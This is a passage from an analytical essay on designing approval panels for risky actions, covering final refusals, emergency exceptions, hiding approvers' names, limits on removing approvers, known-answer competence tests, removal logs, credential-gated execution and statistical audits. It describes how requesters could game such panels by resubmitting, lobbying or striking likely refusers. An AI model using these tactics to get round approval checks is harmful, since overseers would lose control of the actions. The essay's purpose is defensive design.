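A company could rule that a request gets only one panel and that a refusal is final. Replacements would come only from the ordered list, and only when an approver cannot serve. This removes the advantage of resubmitting, but it also means that mistaken refusals cannot be corrected. If each of three approvers wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests, and their mistakes are independent, a unanimity rule blocks 14% of safe requests.

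Some refused requests deserve another hearing because the unit has fixed the problem, but someone must decide whether the new request is really different. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for recording approvals, ties each approval to the evidence that the reviewer saw, which could help an official compare the new file with the old one. The same panel could hear the revised request, which would prevent the unit from seeking a friendlier panel. But by then the unit might know who had refused and put pressure on that person.

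Emergencies need an exception, since an action to stop a serious failure may not be able to wait for a panel. The exception can become routine, so another body should review each use afterward.

### Keeping names hidden until the decision

If the requester does not know who the approvers are, she cannot research them, lobby them or invent conflicts of interest for them. She can only use any strikes at random, so the chance of drawing a refuser stays at 30%.

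Keeping approvers' names secret also prevents people from raising real conflicts of interest. An approver might be the requester's business partner and fail to mention it, and colleagues who know about the partnership could not object because they wouldn't know who the approver was. An independent official who knows the names could check for conflicts instead, but would need access to personal information and would have to resist pressure from management. Anonymous approvers would also have to question the requester in writing rather than face to face, which makes it easier for the requester to give evasive answers.

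Revealing the names afterward makes approvers accountable but lets requesters build profiles of them. When a panel approves unanimously, everyone learns how each member voted. When it refuses, the chance that a given member was a refuser rises from 30% to 46%, and the results of a few more panels could show whether that member is one. A company could publish the panel's reasons without its members' names and show the names only to an auditor. The people affected by a bad approval would then have to rely on the auditor to hold anyone responsible.

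### Written reasons and the incompetent approver

A rule could require requesters to give a written reason for any removal, but Batson's record suggests that this alone would achieve little, because a requester could always say that an approver was slow or seemed disengaged. A rule modeled on Washington's Rule 37 would instead block a removal if an informed observer could view the approver's expected refusal as a factor. It could also presume some reasons invalid, such as that the approver is too cautious or has refused similar requests before.

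Such a test will sometimes keep an incompetent person on the panel. If an approver refuses often because she misunderstands the files, a request to remove her will look like an attempt to get rid of a skeptic. The requester also has no reason to report an approver who says yes to everything, even though he in effect reduces a panel of three to two and raises the chance of approval from 34% to 49%.

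It would be better to judge competence when people join the roster, before anyone knows which requests they will decide. As Anthropic's experiment suggests, a company could mix test requests with known answers into an approver's work, and remove anyone who approves plainly dangerous actions or refuses plainly safe ones, applying the same standard to everyone. This would take staff time and give power to whoever writes the tests, since a manager could label as "safe" the actions that cautious people tend to refuse. Someone outside management should write or review the tests.

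### Logged removals and statistical audits

A log of every removal would cost little and could be useful later, as FINRA's was in the Leggett dispute. The conversation at issue there took place about five years before the case began, but the EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate for a minimum of only six months. A company that expects similar disputes should keep its removal records for much longer, although they will contain personal information that someone could steal or misuse.

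A log alone does not stop an improper action. In the *Guarded Commits* design, only one program holds the credentials needed to carry out the action, and it does so only after finding a valid approval on record. For a random panel, that program could also check that the approvers' names match the draw. A faulty record would then block legitimate work until someone corrected it.

Auditors can use the logs to look for patterns that no single case would reveal. If 30% of the roster would refuse a certain type of request, about 30% of the people who decide such requests should be refusers. Suppose the true figure has fallen to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor would need about 150 individual decisions. That would take about a year if the company seats one panel of three each week, and more than four years if it seats one each month.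 The people responsible might have left by then.

The auditor also needs to know how the people removed would have voted. A company could find out more easily than Zeisel and Diamond did with struck jurors, by sending everyone it removes the same file and asking for a vote that doesn't count. Those votes might be careless, because nothing depends on them, and each one takes another employee's time. But if the people removed would have refused much more often than their replacements, the company would have good reason to investigate.
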